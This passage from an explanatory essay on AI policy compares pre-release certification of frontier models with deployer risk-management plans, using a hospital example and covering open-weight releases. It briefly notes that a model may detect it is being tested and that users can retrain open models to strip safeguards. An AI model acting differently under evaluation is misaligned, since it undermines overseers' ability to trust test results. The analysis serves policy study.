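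A developer that uses its own model knows enough to write a good plan, but outsiders can hardly check whether it follows the plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for secure systems that would alert authorities to internal deployments once these cross a regulatory threshold. It notes that developers already use AI for major parts of their safety work and oversight, which makes outside awareness more urgent.

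### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, which helps the hospital in some ways. With an open-weight model, it has a fixed copy that nobody can replace without its agreement, it can keep patients' records on its own computers, and outside researchers can examine the model directly. But the hospital still lacks the training data, and developers that publish weights are not necessarily open about anything else. Wan and colleagues gave three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, an average score of only 30.

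*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that after releasing an open-weight model, the developer can no longer see who is using it, cut anyone off or withdraw it. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and pass on the altered copy. Ordinary retraining with harmless data can also weaken the safeguards by accident, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own records should test it again afterwards.

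A shared defect also lasts longer. The developer can publish a corrected version, but each deployer has to choose to install it. If 600 of the 1,000 hospitals installed it, the other 400 would still have the defect.

Planning duties also fail to constrain the most worrying users, since someone who downloads a model to build malware will not write a risk-management plan. Tse and colleagues think this danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill. They conclude that developers should apply stricter limits before publishing weights than before selling access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying release to testable safety criteria and withholding any model that cannot meet them. Z.AI, the Chinese company that helped write the framework, publishes open models, so its agreement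 that release is irreversible carries some weight.

An outside check on an open-weight model has to happen before release to work. But a certifier in one country cannot stop a developer in another from publishing weights that anyone can download. For open-weight models released abroad, a country has to rely on its deployers' precautions and on general defences such as better computer security.

### The best case for relying on deployers

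A certifier has to test a model before anyone knows everything people will do with it. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that developers cannot complete risk management before an agent goes into use, and that deployers have to keep refining that work.

The hospital also watches the model in real use, which avoids some of the doubt about whether tests show how a model will behave. Its safeguards, such as the pharmacist's check, can stop errors that no certifier thought to look for.

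A planning duty could also start sooner, because health regulators and bank examiners already supervise many of the organisations involved. It would cover foreign models that no domestic certifier had seen. Coglianese and Crum write that where harms are hidden or hard to define, management-based regulation may often be the only practical option. Planning rules have a record of measured improvements in other industries, while nobody has tried legal certification of frontier models.

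This is a strong argument wherever the harm has to pass through something the deployer controls. It does not apply to a stolen model or a break-in during a developer's own tests. It also depends on deployers doing the work, and independent hospitals have a poor record of testing their models.

### How certification could fail too

Certifiers would have to work with immature tests. They have no agreed level of acceptable risk to test against, and a model may detect that it is being tested. Choosing which models to test is also difficult because, as ARI concedes, computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do.

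Developers could also capture the certifier, so that it serves their interests. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so a certifier would have to hire from those companies or rely on what they tell it. The FAA, for example, relied too heavily on Boeing's staff when it certified the 737 MAX.

Delay costs money and also reduces safety. If 1,000 hospitals are using a defective model, the defect remains until the certifier approves the repair. Certifiers would need a fast route for repairs, which would give developers a reason to describe other changes as repairs.

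A certificate could make people less safe if it led them to drop their own precautions. Kellogg relied on a private auditor's high rating of its peanut supplier, and a hospital might similarly decide that its pharmacists no longer need to check a certified model's answers.

Most of these problems also arise without certification. A hospital that writes its own risk management plan relies on many of the same immature tests, and a developer that judges its own model has a worse conflict of interest than a certifier that is too close to the developer. Delay and false confidence are better reasons for caution about certification, though a good certifier could reduce both by approving fixes quickly and stating what it did not test.

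Certification also keeps a model out of use while the evidence is unclear, but a planning rule lets people use it while deployers look for problems.

This makes even a mediocre certifier valuable for shared defects. If its tests caught half of them, the chance that all 1,000 hospitals failed together would fall from 1% to 0.5% before any patient was exposed to the model. The 50 deployers in the earlier example are more likely to find a defect (64%), but they find it after patients are exposed. If both checks were in place and independent, about 18% of defects would escape detection. The true figure would probably be higher, because certifiers and deployers would use some of the same tests and miss some of the same defects.
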